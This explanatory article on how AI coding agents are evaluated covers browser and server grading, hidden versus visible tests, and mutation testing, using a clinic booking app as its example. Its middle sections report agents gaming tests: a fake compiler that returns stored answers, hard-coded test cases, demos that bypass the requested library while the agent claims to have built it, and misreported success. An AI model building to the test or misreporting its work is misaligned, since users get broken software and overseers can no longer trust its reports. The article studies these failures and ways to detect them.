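According to *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1*, Vals AI changed the rule in November 2026 so that a workflow passes only if every substep succeeds. To limit false failures, a second model reviews each failed check against screenshots and other records, and the failure counts only if that evidence supports it. This is a clear improvement, but the second model reviews only failures, so it can't catch broken features that the browser agent passes.

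On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the ranking with 83.5%, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 80.9% and Gemini 4 Neon with 80.2%. The leading score has risen by more than 20 points since the original paper, even though the scoring rule is now stricter. The effect of the stricter rule is hard to isolate from published scores. Claude Opus 5.5, working alone, scored between 89.8% and 91.5% in Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), which used the old threshold, and it has 78.5% on the current list. Those scores come from separate sets of applications, which may explain part of the drop.

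Small gaps near the top of the list mean little, and the three leading models are within 3.3 points of each other. When Vals AI compared a single Claude Opus 5.5 agent with a team of them on 50 applications, the team scored 3.4 points higher, but the 95% interval ran from 1.4 points lower to 8.3 points higher.

One reason for the uncertainty is that the same model can build a good application on one attempt and a bad one on the next. Tran and colleagues had three models build six applications five times each, and separately graded one set of builds five times. Differences between builds accounted for 74% to 93% of the variation in scores, depending on the model, and inconsistent grading accounted for the rest. Gemini 3.1 Pro's repeated builds scored 19% on average, while the set chosen for repeated grading averaged 38%. A manager who gets a poor application from an agent may therefore get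 a much better one by asking again, but she needs a way to tell which one is better.

### Checking the server as well as the screen

A browser agent sees only what appears on the screen. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) combined browser grading with tests that send requests straight to the server. Their benchmark has 20 tasks that they estimate would each take a human expert 40 to 400 hours. Five of the tasks are to build a copy of a known product, such as Slack. For four of these copies, the lower of the two grades counts, so a polished interface can't make up for a broken server. None of the 13 combinations of model and harness they tried succeeded in more than 30% of attempts across the benchmark.

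Chauhan and colleagues extended the idea to 12 copies of business products, including the appointment scheduler Calendly. Eight models built each product three times from a detailed description. Experts accepted a task only after their own solution scored 100% with both graders on three separate runs. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 74%.

The two graders sometimes gave very different scores. GPT-5.5's copies of HubSpot, a system for managing customers, passed about 85% of the server tests but only about 14% of the browser checks, because users couldn't reach much of the working code through the interface. GPT-5.6 Sol's applications sometimes had the opposite problem, where an action seemed to succeed on the screen but the server had stored the wrong result or nothing. Chauhan and colleagues weight the two graders equally, so a product with the HubSpot copies' figures would score about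 50%. The lower grade, about 14%, better describes what a user could do with it.

The Calendly copies, which closely resemble the clinic's application, passed 84% of the tests of basic functions but only 33% of the scheduling tests. In 16 of the 24 copies, two people could book the same slot at the same moment, which is the clinic's simultaneous-booking fault. In 18 of the 24, the application offered appointments during the hour that doesn't exist when the clocks go forward. In 18 of the 24 copies of Figma, a design tool, users could open other people's private workspaces, which is similar to the ownership fault. These results date from August 2026, so newer models would probably do better. But the pattern is what one would expect if agents remove the failures they can see and leave the ones that appear only with a second user or an unusual date.

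In Vibe Code Bench, by contrast, faults in data handling and server logic made up only 1.9% of the classified failures, and missing features 46.7%. The applications differed, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. A browser agent working alone also has few chances to notice that two requests have corrupted the same record, so the low figure is weak evidence that such faults are rare.

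Another way to get expected answers is to have an agent rebuild a program that already exists. In *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), the agent receives a program it can run but not read, together with the user documentation, and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. The original programs provide the expected answers for almost 250,000 hidden tests across 200 tasks. If the agent is unsure what a program should do, it can run the original. None of the nine models tested by May 2026 fully reproduced any program, and the best passed at least 95% of the tests on only 3% of tasks.

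The hidden tests run 79.7% of the original programs' lines on average, according to *SpecFirst* (2026), so an agent could get about a fifth of the code wrong without failing a test. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* is a 50-task remake with extra controls for duplicated tests, which distort partial scores by counting the same behaviour more than once. The approach needs an existing program to copy, so it can't score an application built from a new idea.

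### What the scores leave unmeasured

Tran and colleagues say they did not assess security, visual design or how easy the code is to maintain, so an application could rank first even if it stored passwords as plain text. They also required every model to use the same web technologies, so the scores may not carry over to other technologies.

Most of these benchmarks also stop when the agent delivers its first version, but a clinic will keep asking for changes. Zhong and colleagues tested how nine models handle such changes. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced a fully correct result on the first try in 46% of cases, and seven of the nine did worse when they had to extend their own code. Adding features to a stable, existing program was easier than building from nothing, so the difficulty seems to come from errors the agents left in their earlier work.

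A benchmark score is also an average over other people's applications. It can help the manager choose a model, but she can't use it to determine whether her own application passes everything or nothing. To find out, she would need workflows written for her clinic, and the published designs show how to run them.

Browser workflows could expose three of the clinic's five faults. One workflow would book two back-to-back appointments, and another would try to move an appointment into an occupied slot. A third would test the refund rule by booking an appointment for 09:00, cancelling it at 15:00 the day before and checking that no refund appears. The application's day-before rule would give a refund, even though the notice is only 18 hours.

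No number of workflows of this kind would catch the other two faults. Vibe Code Bench gives each workflow a fresh browser session and its own accounts and data, so that one can't interfere with another. This keeps the grading fair, but it also means that two patients never compete for the same slot. And a browser agent that only clicks through the interface can't reach the old address, just as the manager couldn't in her demo.

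## What happens when the agent can see the tests?

Zero2Repo hides its tests from the agent, but an agent working on an ordinary project can usually see the tests and revise the code until they all pass. This is a sensible way to build software, but it changes what the pass rate means.

Suppose the clinic's application must do 200 things, the agent gets 70% of them right on the first attempt, and the manager has tests for 50 of them, chosen at random. About 35 of the 50 tests pass, so the pass rate is a fair estimate for the whole application. The agent then repairs the 15 failures. The pass rate rises to 100%, but if each repair fixes only the thing its test checks, only 77.5% of the 200 now work. The agent has done nothing dishonest, but the 50 tests no longer represent the other 150 things because the agent used them to decide what to fix.

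Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while failing the purpose it stands for. The term comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, but researchers now also use it for finished models that work towards a test score. Reward hacking is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) argues that the problem has no permanent cure, because any check is a stand-in for what the user wants, and users often can't say what they want until they see a result that lacks it.

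### Features that pass alone and fail together

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how far visible tests can mislead. Its 30 tasks cover systems software, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Each task has a specification, starter code and two sets of tests. The agent can run the visible tests as it works. There are 59 of these per task on average, and they check one feature at a time. The hidden tests, 93 per task on average, combine features as real use would. The specification requires these combinations to work, and a reference program passes both sets.

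The measure is the gap Δ = v − h, where v is the share of visible tests that a program passes and h is the share of hidden ones. One task is to write a SQL database. Separate visible tests check that it can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A hidden test does all three in one query, joining employees to departments, grouping them by a column that came from the join, and keeping only some of the groups. One agent's program had separate code for each feature, and the grouping code couldn't find the columns that the join had added. The program passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones, so Δ was 65 percentage points.

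The clinic's rescheduling fault is the same kind of fault. Separate tests of booking and moving appointments would pass, and only a test that moves an appointment into an occupied slot would fail.

Zhao and colleagues made about 2,000 runs with three harnesses: Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode. A search program repeatedly prompted the agent for improvements, and two of the three search methods used the visible score to choose which version to keep. Nearly all the combinations came close to full marks on the visible tests, but their hidden scores varied widely. The gap between Claude Code's visible and hidden scores was between 43 and 48 points with every search method. Longer searches did not reliably close the gaps, and in several settings the largest gaps grew.

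Larger tasks had larger gaps. In their abstract, Zhao and colleagues report that the gap grows by 28 points for every tenfold increase in code size. In the body they give 27 points and explain that this is for the 90th percentile, the level that only one run in ten exceeds. The fit has an R² of 0.21, so size accounts for about a fifth of the variation. The worst gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. The largest tasks also include compilers and a kernel, which are harder than a parser in ways that have little to do with length, so an agent's 30,000-line web application need not have a gap as large as a compiler's.

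In the most blatant case, an agent given the task of writing a C compiler produced a 2,900-line program that looked up each visible test program in a table and returned the stored correct output, without compiling anything. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program discarded the real compiler because the fake one scored higher on the visible tests.

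This matters to anyone who asks an agent for several versions of an application and keeps the best one. If the clinic's manager compares the versions using tests the agent could see, she may pick the one that fits those tests most closely but works worst for her patients.

### Is a large gap a sign of cheating?

Δ would usually be positive even if the agent hadn't gamed the visible tests, because combinations of features are harder to get right than single features. Suppose each feature works with probability 0.95, each visible test needs one feature, and each hidden test needs five to work at once. If failures are independent, the program passes 95% of the visible tests and 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of the hidden ones, a gap of 18 points even if the agent never looked at a test. Zhao and colleagues call Δ the "reward hacking gap" and treat a positive value as a sign that the agent has gamed the visible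 tests.

Their own inspection of the programs fits this explanation. Deliberate exploits were rare, and a much larger share of the programs had features that didn't work together or failed on unusual cases. They say the SQL program was not a deliberate hack. Weaker models also had larger gaps, as one would expect if many of the failures came from lack of ability. *Countdown-Code* (2026), another study of reward hacking, has a stricter rule. It counts a program as a hack only if it passes the visible tests, fails the hidden ones, and either copies values from the visible tests or returns fixed answers that could only work for them.

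An experiment could separate the two causes by having some agents build with the visible tests and others from the specification alone. Any extra gap in the first group would come from aiming at the tests. SpecBench doesn't make this comparison, because all three of its test arrangements gave the agent the single-feature tests. However, Zhao and colleagues also ran their tests on the C compiler that Anthropic's agents had written without SpecBench's tests. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points that aiming at SpecBench's visible tests can't explain.

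Almost all of the failures on the hidden tests came from invalid programs, which a C compiler should reject. This one accepted, for example, a program that calls a two-argument function with three arguments. Its builders had relied on a public collection of more than 900 test programs, all of them valid, so the agent could pass them without adding the missing checks. The hidden score also overstates how well the compiler handles new tests, because 150 of the 299 hidden tests came from that same collection. If the compiler passed all 150, as it had during development, it passed only about 66% of the other 149.

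So Δ is best read as how much a visible score overstates a program's quality, whatever the reason, though the reason matters for fixing the problem. Zhao and colleagues added combined tests to the visible set and left the hidden set unchanged. For the SQL database, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, so the agents could do the work once the visible tests required it. For the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points, and for several other tasks it hardly changed.

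*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on an even harder kind of project, building other AI agents for jobs such as translating scientific PDFs. The builder received a written requirement and two example cases, and its product was then tested on six hidden cases that covered more of the requirement. In 11 of the 50 attempts to build from scratch, the product scored at least 90 out of 100 on the visible cases, but those 11 products averaged 9.9 on the hidden ones.

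One of the 11 products had its two visible cases written into the code, but fitting code to the examples was only part of the problem. Of all the hidden runs that Wang and colleagues traced for from-scratch builds, 58% produced no valid result, usually because the product crashed or ran out of time. When they allowed more time per case and made the requirement more explicit, the averages were 70.3 on the visible cases and 31.5 on the hidden ones. That gap is still large, but it is less than half the gap for the 11 products.

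### What kinds of shortcut do agents take, and how often?

*The Verification Horizon* sorts agents' shortcuts into two groups. In the first, the agent uses something available in its working environment, such as the project's history, the tests or the software that runs them. Fitting the code to the visible tests belongs in this group. In the second, the agent looks for somebody else's solution.

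The Qwen team reviewed attempts by one of its models to repair existing software. The model fitted its code to the visible tests in 30% of attempts and retrieved a solution in about 4%. Attempts with fitted code passed 52% of the time, compared with an average of 60% and a rate of 72% for those with a retrieved solution. The team attributes the lower pass rate for fitted code to having already closed the better-known loopholes. The model may also have fitted its code mainly on tasks it couldn't solve, which would lower the pass rate whether or not the loopholes were closed.

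The team then trained a model with a monitor that examined each attempt and reduced the reward for suspicious behaviour. On three benchmarks, passes that involved a shortcut fell from 28.6% of attempts to 0.6%, and clean passes rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. The total pass rate was 68.8% without the monitor and 61.1% with it, so someone who looked only at the test results would have chosen the worse model. But these figures rely on the same monitor to identify clean passes. Training against a monitor rewards shortcuts that it misses, and the team had to keep adding new patterns as training went on.

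How often agents attempt exploits depends heavily on the task and the model. In SWE-Marathon's very long tasks, Desai and colleagues found at least one attempted exploit on 15 of the 20 tasks they audited, although none of the attempts earned any reward. The attempts used between 5% and 45% as much text as honest work on the same task. Rates seem lower in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found serious misrepresentation of success in about 2% of 8,600 coding sessions. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, so figures from earlier models may overstate the current rate.

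### A perfect score for an unused library

An agent can also pass accurate tests without delivering what the user requested. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) gave agents a working data table written with React, a toolkit for building web interfaces. The agents had to rebuild it for a different toolkit, Angular, as a library (code that other programs can call), so that developers could use the same table in many applications.

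The study used 222 tests that operate the table in a browser, for example by clicking a column heading to sort the rows. A browser can't show a library by itself, so the tests run on a small demo application that is supposed to use the library. Ma and colleagues compared three conditions:

- In the first, the agent had no access to the tests.
- In the second, it could run them and see each test's name and result, but not the test code. Its instructions described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal".
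- In the third, it had the same access, but the instructions left out that warning and some other guidance.

Two agents, one using Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5, each made three attempts under each condition, for 18 runs in all. Both ran in GitHub's Copilot harness. Ma and colleagues then checked four parts of each product: row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. They counted a part as bypassed if the demo used its own code for it instead of the library's.

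| Model | Access to tests | Tests passed, of 222 | Parts bypassed, of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | none | 177, 165, 189 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | with warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | without warning | 222, 222, 222 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | none | 148, 166, 173 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | with warning | 221, 222, 161 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | without warning | 222, 221, 221 | 10 |

Without the tests, the agents delivered real libraries that lacked between 33 and 74 of the tested behaviours. They had checked their work with small tests of their own, which didn't cover clicking and dragging. With the tests available, 11 of the 12 runs scored 221 or 222. The other, a GPT-5.5 run in which the agent never ran the tests, scored 161.

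In seven of the 11 high-scoring runs, the demo bypassed the library for at least one part. In some cases the library contained suitable code that the demo never called, and in others it had no such code. One GPT-5.5 run that passed 221 tests was a single 1,758-line file with no library, although the agent's final message listed sorting and selection among the things it had built. In another run, the agent wrote that it would "implement only the behavior the harness can observe".

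Ma and colleagues first found the bypassed parts by tracing which code the demo called. To confirm the result, they replaced the library's code for a part with a no-op, which is code that does nothing, and reran the tests for that part. If the demo uses the library's code, some of those tests should then fail. They disabled column resizing this way in two runs that had each passed all 222 tests, including 29 for resizing. In the Claude run, the number of resizing tests that passed fell from 29 to 17. In the GPT-5.5 run it stayed at 29, because the demo used its own resizing code instead of the library's. In total, they disabled 12 library parts that the demos didn't use, and the number of passing tests never fell. For comparison, they disabled three parts that the demos did use, and the number fell each time.

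Ma and colleagues prefer to call this "building to the test" rather than reward hacking, because the tests were accurate. A correct library would have passed them all, and the agents couldn't read the test code. It is still reward hacking by the broader definition, since the score was nearly perfect but the user didn't get a working library. Better tests of the table's behaviour would not have helped, because the table behaved correctly. The user had also asked for reusable code, which the tests didn't check.

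The study is small, with one task, one harness and three runs in each cell of the table. The demo bypassed the library in five of GPT-5.5's six runs with access to the tests and in two of Claude's six. If the two models were equally prone to this, a split at least that uneven would still occur about a quarter of the time. The comparison with runs without tests also has a weakness, because agents in those runs delivered no demos and so had no demo in which to put duplicate code. Ma and colleagues wrote the demos for those runs and connected them to the libraries. Part of the effect may therefore come from having to write a demo at all. Running agents that had to write a demo but had no tests would show how much.

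Four of Claude's six runs with access to the tests achieved a perfect score and produced a library that the demo used for all four parts, so access to tests can improve the product. Even in those runs, the agent wrote no tests of its own, whereas it wrote 10 or 11 test files in each run without access to the suite.

### Which remedies does the evidence support?

The best-supported remedy is to judge the finished application with hidden tests that combine features. Such tests exposed the fake compiler and the disconnected SQL features, both of which looked almost perfect on the visible tests. The manager could let the agent see tests for booking, moving and cancelling an appointment, but hide one that moves an appointment into an occupied slot. If she tells the agent that it failed the hidden test, that test is no longer hidden, and she needs a new one to judge the repair.

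Hiding every test can prevent most cheating, but it can also make agents' honest work worse. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures cheating with tests that contradict the task, so no program can both pass them and do the task as specified. Hiding those tests cut cheating almost to zero, but hiding the tests on the ordinary versions of the tasks lowered honest performance. Giving agents read-only access restored performance and stopped them from altering the tests, though they could still write special cases to pass them. Wang and colleagues found that, on two of their tasks, giving the builder two visible test cases instead of none raised the average score on hidden tests by 34 and 29 points out of 100. Adding two more cases didn't raise the score on one task and coincided with a lower score on the other. Each condition had only three builds.

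Instructions can help when they name the behaviour to avoid. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave Claude models tasks whose visible tests could be passed only by cheating. Sonnet 5.5 passed 22% of them by writing special cases, compared with less than 3% for Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. On one set of 60 tasks, explicitly telling Sonnet not to do this reduced its count from 22 to 1. In Ma and colleagues' study, GPT-5.5 received a vaguer warning that the tests were not the goal, and it still bypassed the library in both of the runs where it used the tests.

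Asking an agent to check its own work for signs of gaming is less dependable. In an earlier study that accompanies SpecBench, Zhao and colleagues had agents do this while trying to improve programs' scores. When agents checked their work after each improvement in the visible score, the share of runs that improved only that score fell from 79% to 59% on one benchmark but rose from 44% to 65% on another.

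None of these remedies would reveal an unused library. That requires finding out which code produces the output, and reading the code may not be enough. In AgentSWE, a model reviewed the source of every product built from scratch. With the weakest builder excluded, products that scored zero on the hidden cases averaged 44 in this code review, and the others averaged 46.

Disabling code and rerunning the tests is a more direct check. For the clinic, a developer could copy the application, switch off the server's overlap check and run the test that tries to book an occupied slot. If the application still refuses the booking, something else is enforcing the rule. It might be the database, which would be fine. But if it's the page in the patient's browser, a request sent straight to the server could still double-book the clinician. The method only works on code that exists, so it can't find the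 ownership check missing from the clinic's old address.

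## How do you find out whether a test suite would notice a fault?

A test suite is a program's collection of tests. A passing suite is reassuring only if it would have failed on a faulty program. One way to check is to add faults on purpose and see whether the tests fail. DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) set out this idea, called mutation testing, in *Hints on Test Data Selection*.

A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small change, such as < replaced by ≤ or a statement deleted. These copies are called mutants. The tool then runs the tests on each one. A test kills a mutant if it passes on the original program and fails on the mutant. Some mutants are equivalent, meaning that they behave exactly like the original, so no test can kill them. If the tests kill K of M mutants, and E of the M are equivalent, then

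mutation score = K / (M − E).

With 100 mutants, 10 of them equivalent, a suite that kills 63 scores 70%.

Real faults are often bigger than one wrong symbol, so the method needs two assumptions. The first is the competent programmer hypothesis, which Budd, DeMillo and colleagues state in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*. It holds that if a competent programmer who understood the task wrote a wrong program, that program is close to a correct one. The second is the coupling effect. DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward observed that tests which uncover simple errors often uncover much more complex ones too. The first assumption is less safe for coding agents. The clinic's agent programs well enough, but it misunderstood the refund rule, so its code may be more than one small change away from correct.

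### Five mutants of one line

The clinic's overlap check shows how the method works. Two appointments a and b overlap when a starts before b ends AND b starts before a ends. Suppose at first that the application implements this check correctly. The table shows which of four tests kill which of five mutants.

| Mutant | Overlapping: a 9:00–9:30, b 9:15–9:45 | Far apart: a 9:00–9:30, b 11:00–11:30 | b follows a: a 9:00–9:30, b 9:30–10:00 | a follows b: a 9:30–10:00, b 9:00–9:30 |
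|---|---|---|---|---|
| a starts before *or when* b ends | | | | killed |
| b starts before *or when* a ends | | | killed | |
| AND becomes OR | | killed | killed | killed |
| Only "a starts before b ends" | | killed | killed | |
| Only "b starts before a ends" | | | | killed |

Someone testing quickly might write only the "overlapping" and "far apart" tests. Together they run the whole check and produce both of its results, so statement and branch coverage are 100%, but they kill only two of the five mutants. Adding the test where b follows a raises the count to three, and adding the reverse order as well raises it to all five. The overlapping test kills none of the mutants, but it is still necessary because without it, an application that never refused a booking would pass.

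The clinic's real application already has the fault, with ≤ in place of <. A tool that mutates this code will change ≤ back to <, so one of the mutants is the correct program. The two quick tests give the same results on both versions, so the mutant survives. To kill it, a developer has to write a test with back-to-back appointments and decide what answer to expect. The manager's second rule allows such appointments, so a test based on that rule fails on the application and exposes the fault. If the agent instead takes the expected answer from its own code, the new test kills the mutant and raises the mutation score, but the fault remains. Mutation testing can find an untested case, but the right answer has to come from the specification.

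### Mutants that no test can kill

*Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) gives a simple example of an equivalent mutant. A loop counts up from zero in steps of one and stops when the count equals 10. Changing "equals 10" to "is at least 10" doesn't change the loop's behavior, because it still stops when the count reaches 10.

No tool can recognise every equivalent mutant. Suppose a mutant differs from the original only in what it prints after some calculation finishes. The mutant is equivalent exactly when the calculation never finishes, so a perfect detector could tell whether any given calculation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that for every calculation.

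People or language models decide which surviving mutants are equivalent, and they sometimes get it wrong. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) cites estimates that 5–20% of mutants are equivalent. Language models recognise many of these, but *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) found that they make mistakes on subtle points of a language, such as exactly when the ++ operator changes a variable. These mistakes affect the score. If tests kill 60 of 100 mutants, the score is 60% if none of the 40 survivors is equivalent and 75% if 20 of them are.

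### Do mutants stand in for real faults?

*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) provides the main evidence. The study used 357 faults that developers had fixed in five open-source Java programs. When developers fix a fault, they usually add or strengthen a test that reveals it. This gave 480 pairs of suites that differed by a single test, where one suite missed the fault and the other caught it. If mutants resemble real faults, the suite that caught the fault should also detect more mutants. It did in 75% of pairs, but it ran more of the program's statements in only 46%.

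Of the faults, 73% were coupled to at least one mutant, meaning that a test which caught the fault also killed a mutant that the earlier tests had missed. Changed comparisons and deleted statements were among the mutants most often coupled to real faults, so these mutants suit the clinic's overlap check. But when the new test ran no additional statements, it killed only two more mutants on average, so a suite can become able to catch a real fault while its score barely changes. For 17% of the faults, Just and colleagues could think of no kind of mutant that would represent them. Most of these faults were wrong algorithms that developers had to rewrite.

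Coverage has weaker support. Inozemtseva and Holmes built 31,000 suites by drawing tests at random from five large Java programs, and compared each suite's coverage with the share of mutants it killed. Suites with higher coverage killed more mutants, but they also contained more tests. Among suites of equal size, the correlation fell from above 0.8 to about zero for the date library Joda Time, and from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85 for Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents. Stricter kinds of coverage were hardly more informative. *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014), however, found that statement coverage predicts mutant kills well. That study compared different projects, while Inozemtseva and Holmes compared suites for the same program, so both results can be right. Low coverage reliably reveals code that nobody has tested, but high coverage is much weaker evidence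 that the tests are good.

In *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, Papadakis, Shin and colleagues then compared the mutation scores of test suites of equal size. They found that the correlation with real faults also became weak, and concluded that most of it had come from suite size.

Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) replied in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*. Four of the eight had also worked on the 2014 study of real faults, so they were not neutral, but their main objection is mathematical. A suite either catches a given fault or misses it, and a correlation with a yes-or-no outcome can't reach 1. If the score follows a bell curve, the ceiling is about 0.8 when half the suites catch the fault, and it falls as the split becomes more uneven. For one fault in the data, 23 of the 6,068 available tests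 revealed it. A random tenth of those 6,068 tests contains at least one of the 23 about 91% of the time, so the ceiling is 0.56 however good the mutation score is. It is lower for larger suites.

This undermines the case that suite size explains everything, but it doesn't establish how strong the true relationship is. Chen and colleagues also simulated choosing tests for 231 real faults. For any given number of tests, they caught the most faults by choosing tests that increased coverage until it stopped rising, and then tests that killed more mutants. That order makes sense because a test can't kill a mutant in code it never runs.

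### How strong are the tests that agents write?

Agents' tests are usually correct but often weak. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) gave agents detailed specifications of 165 existing command-line programs and asked for a complete test suite for each, without showing them the program. Each program had an average of 74 mutants, which are faulty versions that each break a single requirement. The best agent used Claude Opus 5. On the real programs, 96.1% of its tests passed, but they detected only 55.5% of the mutants. GPT-6 Astra's tests detected 50.1%, and those of the other four models detected less than 40%. The same models were much better at building the software. Claude Opus 5's versions of the programs passed 91.8% of the reference tests.

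A test suite can miss a fault because it never supplies an input that reveals the fault, or because it checks the output too loosely. Both happened with a program that searches code for patterns. The program has to accept several files at once, and one mutant ignored every file after the first. GPT-5.6 Sol's suite missed this mutant because its tests only ever supplied one file. The program can also generate a setup script for a command shell called Elvish, and another mutant produced a script for a different shell. Claude's test passed anyway because it checked only that the output was long and mentioned the right commands.

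When GPT-5.6 Sol could run the real program while writing tests, more of its tests were valid, but its mutation score rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%, so incorrect expected outputs were evidently not the main limit on its score. Three models' test suites combined killed 59% of mutants, compared with 54% for Claude's suite alone.

These mutants are harder to detect than ordinary faults because Egashira and colleagues refined them so that few reference tests would detect each one. The scores therefore don't mean that agents' tests miss nearly half of all faults. But the specifications were unusually thorough. On 30 of the programs, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 25.5% to 4.0% when it worked from the developers' own documentation instead. A clinic manager's four rules are closer to that documentation than to the thorough specifications.

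Agents write better tests for small changes to code they can see. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) found that tests agents wrote while repairing existing projects killed 68.1% of 1,962 mutants of the code the agents had changed.

Telling a model which mutants survived can considerably raise the mutation score of its tests. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) did this repeatedly and reached about 89% on two collections of small Java programs. The clinic's manager could ask her agent to do the same, but she should hide some mutants from it, for the same reason she hides some tests.

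### Language models as a source of mutants

Traditional tools apply fixed rules throughout the code, and many of the resulting mutants are uninteresting. A language model can instead write faults of a chosen kind. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for privacy. The model receives some code, its existing tests and an example of a past privacy bug, and writes a version of the code with a similar bug. If the existing tests miss the bug, the model judges whether the mutant behaves differently from the original, and then tries to write a test that passes on the original and fails on the mutant.

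From 10,795 classes (units of code), the system made 9,095 mutants that the existing tests missed. The model judged 4,660 of these non-equivalent and produced 571 new tests. Of those tests, 277 ran no new lines, so a team that kept only tests that raised coverage would have discarded them. In trials, engineers accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed and considered 36% relevant to privacy. The model alone recognised 47% of the equivalent mutants. Simple processing beforehand raised this to 96%, an easy improvement because a quarter of all the mutants had no real change in the code.

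All these tests pass on the current program, so they protect it against future mistakes but can't reveal a fault it already has. Meta has since tried to catch faults as changes introduce them. In *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model read a proposed change, infer its purpose and list ways it might go wrong. The system builds those mistakes into copies of the old version and writes tests that pass on the old version and fail on the copies. It then runs the tests on the proposed change. A failure means the change has altered something the old version did, perhaps by accident.

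Between mid-September and the end of October 2025, Becker and colleagues asked engineers about 41 such failures. Eight were real bugs, and four of those would have caused serious failures. Most of the warnings were false alarms, but engineers needed only a few minutes to dismiss each one. The clinic could use this method when it asks for new features, but not for the first version, which has no earlier version to compare it with.

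### Removing one safeguard from a whole application

Changing one symbol at a time suits a calculation such as the overlap check. In a whole application, serious failures also come from permissions, the database and configuration, so a mutant can be a copy of the application with a safeguard in one of these areas removed. *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) does something similar for systems in which several AI agents share work, using mutants that change which agents each agent may hand tasks to and which tools it may use. The best ordinary test suite it compared killed 71.7% of these mutants.

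For the clinic, a developer could list every permission check, database transaction (a group of changes that must all happen or all fail) and protective setting, and make one mutant for each.

| The mutant lacks | A test that would kill it |
|---|---|
| the ownership check on the current page for patient records | Log in as one patient and ask the server for another patient's record |
| the transaction that saves a payment and its appointment together | Force the second save to fail and check that the first is undone |
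| the setting that keeps the database private | Try to read the database from outside without logging in |

The manager's demo would have looked the same on all three mutants. Automated tests that click through the whole application may do little better, because they run a lot of code but check only a few results. Teamscale's *What does Code Coverage Really Mean?* reports that the whole-system tests of one application had a 71.5% chance of missing a bug.

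A mutant can survive even when the tests are adequate, because the database may enforce the same rule as the server check that the developer removed. She can check for this by removing both protections. If the tests still pass, the suite has a gap.

Timing can also make a mutant hard to kill. Suppose the application prevents simultaneous bookings with a lock, which makes the second request wait for the first, and a mutant removes the lock. A test that sends two requests at once will kill this mutant only when they collide. If that happens in 5% of runs, the developer needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of killing it. It is quicker to add a short pause between looking up the slot and saving the booking, in both the original and the mutant, so that the requests collide nearly every time. A test that sometimes fails on the original can produce false kills. Egashira and colleagues ran each suite three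 times on the original program and dropped any test whose result varied.

These copies belong in a separate test environment with invented patients, because a copy with its database open to the internet would expose any real records in it.

### The cost, and what a sample can miss

Mutation testing multiplies the time a suite takes by the number of mutants. If a tool makes 5,000 mutants of an application and the suite takes two minutes, one machine needs about a week. To save time, the tool can stop each run at the first failed test, run only the tests that reach the changed line, or use several machines at once.

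Another option is to test a random sample of the mutants. With 400 mutants, the 95% margin of error is at most about five percentage points, and the work takes about 13 hours. But a sample can easily miss the mutants that matter most. If ten of the 5,000 remove a permission check, a sample of 400 has a 43% chance of including none of them. A better approach is to test every mutant that removes a safeguard and sample the rest. With 25 safeguards and a ten-minute suite, this adds about four hours.

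The larger burden is often people's time, because somebody has to examine the surviving mutants. Google's *An Industrial Application of Mutation Testing* concludes that killing every mutant is neither practical nor desirable, since many would lead developers to write worthless tests. Using a language model to write the mutants adds a charge for each one. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* found that traditional tools remain cheapest overall, but that showing a model the existing tests lowered its cost per genuine gap found.

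### Faults with no line to change

A mutation tool only changes existing code, so it can't delete a check that nobody wrote. The clinic's code for moving appointments has no overlap check, its old address has no ownership check, and nothing prevents two simultaneous bookings. None of these omissions produces a mutant, so the application could have all three faults and a mutation score of 100%.

The refund fault can also go undetected by a suite with a perfect mutation score. The agent mistakenly put the boundary at midnight, and its tests on either side of midnight kill any mutant that moves the boundary by a minute. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (2026) examined suites from 11 models and found that coverage and mutation scores can be informative when the code is probably correct already and the aim is to catch later mistakes,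 but nobody can assume that an application an agent has just finished is probably correct.

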